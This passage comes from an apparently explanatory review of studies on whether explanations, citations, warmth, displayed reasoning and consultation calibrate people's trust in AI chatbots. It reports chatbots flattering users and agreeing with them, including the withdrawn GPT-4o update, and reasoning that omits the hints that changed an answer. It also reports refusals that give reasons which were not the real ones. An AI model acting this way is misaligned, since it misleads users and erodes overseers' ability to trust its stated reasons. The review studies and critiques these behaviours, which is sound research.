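When participants saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. When participants rated how well Theta had justified its answer, explanations without sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions, with the share of wrong answers that prompted one falling from 65 to 28 percent.

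In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations likewise made no detectable difference to how well people told right advice from wrong. Participants had some ability to tell them apart, since across all versions of the interface they overrode about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice.

An explanation may affect trust even when it has no content. Kim and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which flawed and meaningless explanations increased trust and reliance. For example, a nutrition app might recommend a meal "because it suits your profile," which sounds like a reason but gives the user nothing to check. People who lack time or knowledge tend to judge explanations by surface features such as fluency, and chatbots are fluent whether or not they are right. Visible reasoning about the user's interests could increase trust in the same way.

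Explanations can still help if they make an answer easier to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, summarises earlier experiments as showing that the value of explanations depends on effort. A simple way to set this out is to suppose that people check an answer when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

$$p \cdot d \cdot w > c$$

Here *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *w* is the harm from accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the effort of checking. Suppose a wrong answer would take an hour to fix, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and the person thinks the answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Checking is then worth up to 4.8 minutes of their time. If a polished explanation lowers their estimate to 2 percent, checking is worth just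 under one minute, and they will skip a check that takes three minutes. But if the explanation also lays out the evidence so clearly that checking takes 30 seconds, they should still check.

One of Theta's wrong answers was easy to check. The answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still accepted 70 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent explanations. This fits the account that people rely less on wrong answers when checking takes less effort, but only three questions had such contradictions, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

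### Citations

A citation suggests that someone else supports the answer, and it gives the user a way to check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how much the mere presence of citations affects trust. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no links, one link or five. Some participants saw links from a web search on the answer, while others saw random links from other participants' questions.

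Answers with links earned more trust than answers without them, and five links earned no more trust than one. Random links earned less trust than relevant ones. According to the paper's abstract, even random links raised trust above the level for no links, but its results support this less directly. In the only direct comparison, answers whose random links participants had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, and answers with no links averaged 7.73. The difference was not significant. If random links do raise trust, they probably do so among people who don't check them.

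Participants hovered the mouse over a link to check its web address on just under 10 percent of the answers that had links (193 of 1,976). They trusted the answers they checked less. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that sceptical people check more, though seeing an address unrelated to the question may also have lowered their trust. The experiment can show that links raise trust, but not whether they improve calibration, because it didn't record whether the answers were right.

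The sources did help in the experiment with Theta, raising acceptance of right answers from 67 to 73 percent and lowering acceptance of wrong ones from 78 to 68 percent. Explanations had raised both. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could often find the correct answer. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the answer they were given was wrong, they reached the correct one 37 percent of the time if they opened a link and 24 percent if they didn't. Part of that difference may be because more careful people chose to click.

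This benefit depends on the quality of the sources. Kim and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented sources. Someone who never opens the links will find it hard to tell such an answer from a well-supported one.

Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers, but they are not the best choice for every assistant. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, the table's figures imply that people would decide correctly 69 percent of the time with sources alone and 74 percent with sources and an explanation. As with the notice in the worked example, accepting more answers, both right and wrong, helps when most are right and accepting a wrong one does little extra harm. If acceptance rates stayed the same, sources alone would produce more correct decisions only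 if the AI was right less than about 57 percent of the time.

### Making people think first

Designers can also slow users' acceptance of AI advice, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's or by adding a delay, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* concludes from earlier work that it may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. The two-step procedure common in experiments on appropriate reliance is a form of cognitive forcing, so those experiments may underestimate how readily people accept advice in ordinary use. Answering first doesn't always prevent overreliance, since Jones and colleagues' students had all given their own answer before the assistant persuaded many of them to abandon it.

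Milder ways of encouraging a second look also take time. In the 2024 medical experiment, participants spent 2.23 minutes on questions with impersonal hedges and 1.84 minutes on those without. In the Theta experiment, they spent about twice as long on a question when they opened a source (2.11 minutes, against 1.08). If an assistant is right 19 times in 20 and people pause before every answer, most of that time goes to answers that needed no checking. Pausing only before doubtful answers would take less time, but it requires a signal that identifies them, and the model's uncertainty could not do this in the puzzle game.

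People may also like the more protective designs less. First-person hedges lowered participants' intention to use the medical search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed. In the Theta experiment, participants rated the justification for right answers 4.45 out of 7 when they saw only sources and 5.99 when they also saw an explanation, even though the explanation made them more likely to accept wrong answers. A company that chose between these designs by user ratings would pick the one that led users to accept more wrong answers.

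## Replies that say or show that the user's concerns were weighed

User ratings also shape how chatbots respond to people's worries. Suppose someone with mild kidney disease asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a bad back, and adds that they worry about their kidneys. Ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys, so the worry should affect the advice. The reply might suggest that it did in any of four ways:

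- it acknowledges the worry ("You mentioned your kidneys");
- its wording is warm or agreeable ("You're absolutely right to be careful");
- it comes with visible reasoning that mentions the interests of the user or of other people ("The user is anxious about kidney damage, so I should put safety first");
- it gives a reason for a refusal or warning ("I won't suggest a dose because of your kidneys").

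To test whether a user's worry about kidneys affected the advice, someone could ask the same question without mentioning kidneys. If the dose and the warnings stay the same, the worry changed only the wording. One comparison proves little, because some worries should not change the advice. For example, someone who fears that a vaccine contains a microchip should get the same medical advice as everyone else. A fair test therefore needs many questions whose right answer depends on the worry.

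### How training can produce the words alone

Companies train chatbots partly on example replies and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply among the qualities the company tries to score.

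Of the four behaviours, acknowledging a concern is the easiest for a model to learn without weighing the concern. The concern is already in the user's message, so a model trained on examples that open by restating it can do the same whatever advice follows. Warm, agreeable wording scores well whenever raters enjoy it, even though they may not know whether a recommended dose is right.

Training often rewards only the final answer, so a model's visible reasoning may mention considerations that had no influence on its advice. A model may also learn to refuse certain requests and usually add a sentence about safety. It could then refuse because the message names a drug, but give the risk to the user's kidneys as the reason.

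A statement that the user's concerns were weighed can be true. Advice that takes a user's weak kidneys into account is more likely to be correct, so scoring replies for correctness encourages real weighing of the user's concerns.

### Agreement and warmth

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Jones and colleagues found only a correlation between flattery and persuasion, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, assigned agreement at random. Across three experiments, 2,405 American participants got a reply about a personal conflict that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. Two experiments used scenarios adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns.

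After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeable AI felt about 25 percent more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one, and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. People also trusted the agreeable AI more. In the live chat and one of the scenario experiments, they rated it 6 to 8 percent higher on capability and reliability and 6 to 9 percent higher on morality and integrity. They rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again.

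The increase in perceived capability is odd, since taking someone's side in a quarrel is no evidence of skill. But the increase fits Lee and See's suggestion that people infer how well a system performs from what they think its purpose is. The questionnaire items listed in an earlier preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) include "meticulous" and "dependable" as well as "considerate" and "has goodwill".

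In the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. They tested no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may reflect dislike of an AI told to find fault. The experiments therefore can't show how much more people trust an agreeable AI than a balanced one.

The agreeable replies seemed attentive to the user's concerns, but they were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Few users would notice the omission, because the other person isn't there to object.

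Warm wording had much less effect than agreement. One of the scenario experiments compared a friendly, human-like style with a machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a chatbot sound less friendly would probably do little about sycophancy.

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep their content, and trained five models on them. They then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong on 4 to 35 percent of questions, depending on the model and task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.43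 percentage points higher on average, although the abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 points.

The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. So the warm models lost the most accuracy with people who might especially welcome warmth. Training three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style had effects ranging from a 3-point increase in error rates to a 13-point decrease, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the problem. In their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues report that instructing two models to be warm, without retraining them, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

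All five models are now old, and a developer who rewarded accuracy and warmth together might avoid much of the loss. The experiment also didn't measure users' trust. *Tricking into Trusting?* (Krämer, Lamia and colleagues, 2025) did, in an experiment with 617 people that varied whether ChatGPT showed "typing behavior" and whether it addressed the user personally. The typing display raised trust in ChatGPT's benevolence. The abstract reports no such rise for ability or integrity, and none from the personal address. *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025) also reports that human-like cues do not always work. But if users trust warmer chatbots more, training for warmth could raise trust while lowering accuracy.

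### Showing the chatbot's "thinking"

Many chatbots now display some reasoning before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the chatbot gave its advice. In one version, the chatbot promised empathy and validation, and in the other, it promised expertise and reliable evidence.

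A language model wrote the panel's text from a separate instruction, while the instruction for the advice was the same in every group. Participants therefore could not learn from the panel how the chatbot had arrived at its advice. Yet the emotional version raised ratings of emotional responsiveness, which included the item "The chatbot considered my mental state", from 35 to 49 out of 100. The expert version raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72. One participant in the expert group wrote, "It affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources."

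Only one of the four items in that combined score measured trust, so the rise could have come mostly from participants feeling understood. The panel also added a pause, which some participants took as a sign of effort. The pause can't explain everything, because the emotional and expert versions both lasted five seconds and the emotional one still scored higher on emotional responsiveness. Some participants were disappointed when the advice turned out to be generic, and one complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". They were checking the promise against the advice, which is possible when the promise is about empathy or detail but much harder when it is about evidence.

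Reasoning about the problem itself may be more useful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
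|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

According to the abstract, full reasoning made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct, but in the table, acceptance rose only for correct answers. Each group had just 25 people, who together judged about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, so differences smaller than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. For wrong answers, every difference in acceptance from the first row is smaller than that.

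Participants were poor judges of when the reasoning had helped them. They judged 56 percent of answers correctly when they called the full reasoning helpful, and 67 percent when they called it unhelpful. They also accepted more answers when they called it helpful (87 percent, compared with 36 percent).

A derivation is better evidence that advice is sound than a promise to be careful, because a wrong answer can show up as a faulty step, while the same promise can precede good or bad advice.

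### Whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested whether models mention hints that changed their answers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The average was 53.9 percent for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model gives way to the user's opinion. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points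 apart, so these figures depend on the method used.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although final answers may omit it for brevity. Either way, users see the final answers, which are less informative than the reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries in place of the full reasoning.

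Newer models that are trained to reason before answering have done better on such tests. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that these models described the cues that had influenced them much more reliably than other models did. The paper also found signs that reward models, which score replies during training, make responses less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely so.

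For someone reading that a chatbot considered their kidneys, though, these tests measure the wrong thing. They start from an influence and ask whether the model mentioned it. The reader starts from a mention and wants to know whether there was an influence. By Bayes' rule, the mention should multiply the odds that the worry changed the advice by

$$\frac{P(\text{worry mentioned} \mid \text{it changed the advice})}{P(\text{worry mentioned} \mid \text{it did not change the advice})}$$

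The planted hints estimate only the top line, which is how often a model mentions a worry that mattered. A model that mentions the worry 90 percent of the time, whether or not it mattered, would look very faithful on the hint test, but its mentions would be worthless as evidence. A model that mentions the worry 40 percent of the time when it mattered and 10 percent when it didn't would look unfaithful, but each mention would multiply the odds that the worry mattered by four. A company that trained its chatbot to acknowledge every worry would push both lines towards 100 percent and make the acknowledgement uninformative.

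*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) altered models' written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. A developer could use this method to delete the sentence about kidneys from the reasoning and see whether the dose changes. This would miss a worry that influenced the answer directly from the user's message, so the developer should also compare answers with and without the worry in the message.

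### Reasons for refusals and warnings

Users can learn little about what a chatbot will refuse from how considerately it refuses. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, models trained to be warmer refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did on a standard test.

The content of a reason can be more useful than its tone. If the chatbot declines to suggest a dose of ibuprofen "for your safety", the user has nothing to examine, but if it says that ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys, the user can look that up or reply that their latest blood test was normal. If the chatbot then refuses in the same words, the user learns that the kidney risk was probably not the whole reason. The refusal may come from a general rule about medicines, which might be a perfectly good rule.

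Such checks also take little effort, because someone asking about their own life already knows many of the relevant facts.

Warnings, like hedges, are informative only if they vary with the danger, so advice to consult a doctor at the end of every medical answer is uninformative. Palod and colleagues' experiment tested a fuller kind of warning, arguments for and against each specific answer. People who saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

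### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI said the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

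The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks did not test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

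OpenAI had a reason to present the episode as an honest mistake, and it offers its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. Its admission that it overruled its testers is easier to believe because it is unflattering. The company acted on a real signal about what users liked, but a thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time, before the user has acted on it by apologising to a friend or quitting a job. Companies should still listen to users, whose feedback also helped OpenAI spot the problem once the update was out, but they need to ask about more than whether people liked the reply.

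### What an acknowledgement can add

An acknowledgement can improve the advice that follows. If a reply includes "You mentioned your kidneys. What did your last blood test show?", the user may supply a fact that changes the dose. If the reply mentions the wrong worry, the user can correct it before acting on the advice. Even a plain restatement of the concern is some evidence that the model processed the relevant part of a long message, though not that the advice uses it.

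People may also say more to a chatbot that seems to care. A participant who saw the emotional panel in Cox and colleagues' experiment wrote, "It let me be more open with it." The chatbot replied only once to each problem, so the researchers could not tell whether openness led to better advice. Openness may also make the advice worse, because people may mention their sadness as well as their symptoms, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models fell furthest behind the originals when users expressed sadness. Acknowledgement is most likely to help when the chatbot also asks for facts and has not learned to agree with whatever the user says.

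### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests a plain statement such as "I considered your concerns" on its own. Cox and colleagues came closest, but their panels contained much more than that, added a pause, and introduced advice whose accuracy nobody checked.

A direct test could use questions like the one about ibuprofen, where the usual advice is wrong for the person asking. Half the replies would give advice that suits the person's condition, and half would give the usual advice. The researchers would add the statement to a random half of each kind and an equally long neutral sentence to the rest, keeping the wording and timing otherwise identical. Participants would decide whether to follow the advice. They could consult a leaflet first and would earn a bonus for deciding well. They would also rate the chatbot's ability and its benevolence separately.

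If the statement raised acceptance of suitable and unsuitable advice equally, it would have raised trust without improving calibration. The statement might help people if it prompted them to check the leaflet, as some hedges did in the medical search experiment. With acceptance around 70 percent, the researchers would need about 660 independent decisions in each of the four combinations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the statement's effects on the two kinds of advice. That is over six times as many decisions as in each cell of Palod and colleagues' table.

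The researchers would attach the statement at random, so participants could not learn anything about the advice from it. Another group could use a chatbot that made the statement only when the person's condition had changed the advice, and could find out after each decision whether the advice had been suitable. If this group came to follow the advice more when the statement appeared and less when it didn't, then telling people that their concerns were weighed could help them calibrate their trust.

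## Being consulted, and hearing that others were

A company can ask people about their concerns while it is still deciding what its chatbot should do, before the chatbot can acknowledge any worries that users type in. Psychologists have studied this kind of consultation in courts and workplaces, and found that people tend to judge a decision fairer if they had a chance to state their view. This is known as the voice effect.

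### Speaking too late to matter

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) gave 179 students a task and set them a goal for it. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the goal judged it fairer than those who never spoke did.

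*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes two common explanations of the voice effect. One is influence, since people who can present their side may get a better result. The other is respect, since asking for someone's view suggests that they matter and that the decision-maker means well. The experiment supports both. Speaking early was better than speaking late, as we would expect if influence matters, but influence can't easily explain why speaking late was better than not speaking at all.

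In Mayer and colleagues' terms, letting people speak late is evidence of benevolence but not of ability. The students who spoke late may have been right to call the procedure fairer, because listening to people is part of treating them fairly, but they would have been wrong to infer that the experimenter had chosen a better goal.

### Pseudo voice

If giving an opinion helps people even when it changes nothing, a decision-maker can get some of the benefits of consultation without using what people say. Asking for people's views with no intention of considering them is called pseudo voice, and a suggestion box that nobody opens is an example. If staff believe that someone reads the suggestions, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the suggestions are being read.

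Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied what happens when employees suspect pseudo voice. They surveyed 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare institution about their opportunities to influence decisions, their manager's interest in their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict their team had. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, de Vries concludes that perceived pseudo voice led employees to keep quiet, which in turn increased conflict.

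In the survey, employees with more opportunity to speak up generally reported doing so more, and those who spoke up more reported less conflict. This pattern weakened as employees saw their manager as less interested, until it was no longer detectable. The survey did not show that employees who saw their manager as uninterested would have been better off with no voice at all. It also measured everything at the same time, so conflict may have led people to keep quiet, rather than keeping quiet leading to conflict.

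The researchers put the same questions to 14 managers. On a scale from 1 to 7, the managers rated disregard for employees' input at 2.50, and the employees rated it at 2.08. De Vries writes that managers disregarded input "on more occasions than their employees suspected", but the questions measured agreement with statements, not how often input was disregarded. A gap of 0.42 points with so few managers is weak evidence that employees overestimated how much their views counted. The comparison is still the right kind for studying calibration, because it checks employees' beliefs about their influence against their managers' reports.

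*Voice is Sometimes Enough* describes a stronger finding from earlier research on political trust (Ulbig, 2008), that having a voice people see as without influence can be worse than having no voice. It adds that the effect may depend on descriptive representation, meaning how closely officials resemble the people they represent. But people who already distrust a government are likely to assume that it ignored them, so their sense that they had no influence may be a result of distrust as well as a cause.

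Employees can at least compare what they suggested with what their manager did. Someone who comments on a chatbot rarely learns what the company did with the comment, so pseudo voice could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Building an algorithm with the people it affects

Participants can also have a direct and visible influence on an algorithm. In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues described in *WeBuildAI* how they built one this way with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how to weigh need against driving distance.

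Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 donors, volunteers, and staff of recipient organisations and 412 Food Rescue. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty and other factors. A program estimated from these choices how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever of the two models represented their views better.

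For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are *m* possible recipients, a model that ranks one of them in position *k* gives it *m* − *k* points:

$$\text{Borda score of a recipient} = \sum_{\text{all models}} (m - k)$$

Suppose a volunteer's model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and a school third, while a donor's model ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. If first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, the shelter gets 3 points, the pantry 2 and the school 1, so the algorithm recommends the shelter. In the real system, some groups' votes counted for more than others', and a human dispatcher made the final choice.

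Participants said this process made them see the algorithm and the organisation as fairer and more trustworthy. One said the algorithm used "everybody's brain power". Several also became more sympathetic to the staff after trying to make the decisions themselves.

One volunteer, by contrast, came to trust the organisation less. When she compared her own model with the average for the staff, she saw that they gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because so many people had shaped it. The consultation lowered her trust in the organisation by showing her something true about the staff's priorities, which is how an informative sign should work.

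The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It spread them more evenly than the staff had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68 (zero means that every organisation gets the same number). It also favoured poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6 percent compared with 18.3 percent, and the median trip was slightly shorter. The simulation did not include an algorithm built without participants, so part of the improvement may have come from replacing rushed human choices with a consistent rule. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the donations even more evenly, but without favouring poorer areas.

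Participation probably did affect the balance, though. The staff's models put much more weight on travel time and on how recently an organisation had received food, while the other groups weighed most factors about equally. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned that many did not. An algorithm built from the staff's views alone would probably have done less for poorer areas.

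The study was small, and the interviewers had also built the system, which may have made participants reluctant to criticise it. The study also left out the people with the most at stake, those who eat the food, even though participants said that "everybody" had contributed. The researchers had no contact details for these people and thought them too unfamiliar with how deliveries worked, so staff of the recipient organisations represented them.

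### Changing the result

People may also want a say after an algorithm has decided. In an experiment on procedural justice, Lee and colleagues had 71 people in 23 small groups use the website Spliddit to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. Each person entered how much they valued each item, and an algorithm divided the items. Participants rated how fair the result was, then saw an explanation of the method with everyone's preferences, and rated the result again. Finally, they could try other divisions, discuss them and change the result as a group before giving a last rating.

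| | Fairness of own share | Fairness of the whole division |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the result | 5.38 | 4.79 |
| After the explanation | 5.19 | 5.04 |
| After the chance to change it | 6.00 | 5.92 |

*Average ratings out of 7, calculated from separate averages for participants who at first found the result fair and those who found it less fair.*

The explanation had little overall effect because it raised some participants' ratings and lowered others'. Some participants learned that an odd-looking division matched what others wanted. Others learned that they had come off worse than they thought, or that the algorithm used an idea of fairness they didn't share. Those who had first rated their own share as fair lowered their rating from 6.50 to 5.89, while the others raised theirs from 3.56 to 4.04. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, so some of this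 change would have happened anyway, but the interviews suggest that many participants did learn something.

Being able to change the division raised both ratings, although only five of the 23 groups (22 percent) changed anything. This looks like the voice effect, but participants also had better grounds for their higher ratings than the students who spoke too late had for theirs. Seventeen people said they had tried alternatives and seen how hard it was to improve on the algorithm's division.

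Every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined control with conversation. Some participants said the result felt fair because they had heard the reasons behind other people's preferences. To find out how much control added, the researchers would have needed a group that talked but couldn't change anything.

Taking part also made some people less willing to object. Twelve participants blamed unsatisfactory results on what people had entered rather than on the algorithm, and one said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Seven found it hard to complain in the discussion because, by their own numbers, they should have been content. One of them was unhappy with getting her second choice, but everyone could see how highly she had rated it. A company that asks users for their preferences could similarly gain a reason to blame them for bad results.

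### Public values for a chatbot

A chatbot may serve millions of people who disagree about what it should say. One way to consult them is *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which people submit statements about how an AI should behave and vote on each other's. The statements with the broadest support become principles for training a model. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that such principles are often vague. One is "The AI should always do the right thing." Almost any answer could be said to follow that principle, so voting for it gave people little influence over what the model would do.

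Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering it and writes a "values card" that summarises their view. Participants then read short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and vote on whether that person has become wiser. If most say yes, the system records a link from the first value to the second. These links form a map of values, the moral graph, which a developer could use to train a model.

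The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and, for comparison, ran the older voting method with two other groups of 300. Participants in the new process rated it higher on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, meaning whether people recognise and endorse the values used, and 89.1 percent felt it represented them well.

This comparison doesn't show which method would produce a better chatbot. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, and they acknowledge that full legitimacy would also depend on what people thought of such a model's behaviour. They had also designed the winning method themselves. Participants in the new process chatted with an AI that kept thanking them and restating their views, and these signs of consideration may have raised the ratings regardless of how much influence the process gave them.

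A second figure, 89 percent, is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in three ways. In the abstract, it is the share of participants who thought the final graph was fair. In the results section, it is the share who thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. Someone could accept where their own value ended up and still object to the graph as a whole.

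One interview in the paper also shows how someone can feel heard while misunderstanding what they have agreed to. The chatbot's card for a Christian participant said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's interactions with her, and she accepted it for herself and fellow Christians. But the project was collecting values for a shared model, and her card went into the common graph. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but a satisfaction survey would not have revealed it.

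### Watching someone else get a hearing

Most people who use an AI system will never take part in designing it and will at most hear that others did. Experiments on observers test whether hearing this changes their judgement.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans to read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a camera, bail or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, depending on the version. He lost in every version. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had reached the result. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

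In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, an algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than a human. A hearing added 0.30 points, and an understandable decision added 0.31. The second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case, and the results were similar.

| Bail decision made by | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

*Average fairness ratings in the second experiment, from the researchers' regression estimates.*

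A hearing before an AI judge raised fairness ratings by about 0.23 points. A hearing before a human judge raised them by 0.36, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. An AI judge that gave John a hearing still scored lower than a human judge who didn't. Making the AI's decision understandable added about another 0.26 points. If the two effects add up, an AI judge that offers both would score about as well as a human judge who offers neither.

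Legal theorists dispute whether a hearing before a machine means anything. Chen and colleagues discuss Lon Fuller, who held that a court must let the affected person take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On that view, if a machine can't respond to reasons, speaking to it is an empty ritual. Readers in the experiments evidently did not see it that way, but they had read that the hearing let the algorithm judge John's credibility and emotions, which gave them a reason to expect a better-informed decision. The experiments can't show how people would react to a hearing that the algorithm ignored, or to a real system that judged credibility badly.

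An exploratory analysis suggests that the lower ratings for AI judges had more to do with doubts about their accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John had a voice or the judge understood him. If so, evidence that an AI judge decides accurately might do more to make it seem fair than a better hearing would.

Observers also care whether others had a say in political decisions. *Voice in Political Decision-Making* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments with students on decisions about storing carbon dioxide underground. In the first, students trusted the decision-makers more, and were more willing to accept the decision, when interest groups had been able to state their views than when the decision-makers acted alone. In the second, students had less trust in decision-makers who gave a voice to only one kind of group than in those who heard both. A company's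 claim that it "worked with experts" gives readers too little information to judge who took part.

Learning about the people who helped prepare an AI can affect trust similarly. In *Communicating and Combating Algorithmic Bias*, Chen and Sundar (2024) varied what people learned about an AI's training data and the workers who had labelled it. When either appeared racially diverse, people tended to see the system as more representative, which was associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. Diverse labellers could catch mistakes that others would miss, but they don't guarantee an unbiased system. Inviting users to give feedback increased their sense of control, which was also associated with trust.

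People's own results can outweigh such information. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. A favourable decision raised ratings more than describing the algorithm as very biased against particular groups lowered them. A company that surveys its users about fairness may therefore learn mostly how many of them got what they wanted. The robot-judge experiments avoid this problem, because John loses in every version and the readers have nothing at stake.

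### Fairness ratings and wrong decisions

None of these studies compared how often people accepted a system's right outputs with how often they accepted its wrong ones. They mostly measured whether people found a procedure fair or legitimate, trusted the decision-maker or were willing to accept the decision. Some used decisions with no right answer, such as who should get a chocolate bar. In the robot-judge experiments, readers estimated how often the judge was correct, but they had no record of decisions to base the estimate on.

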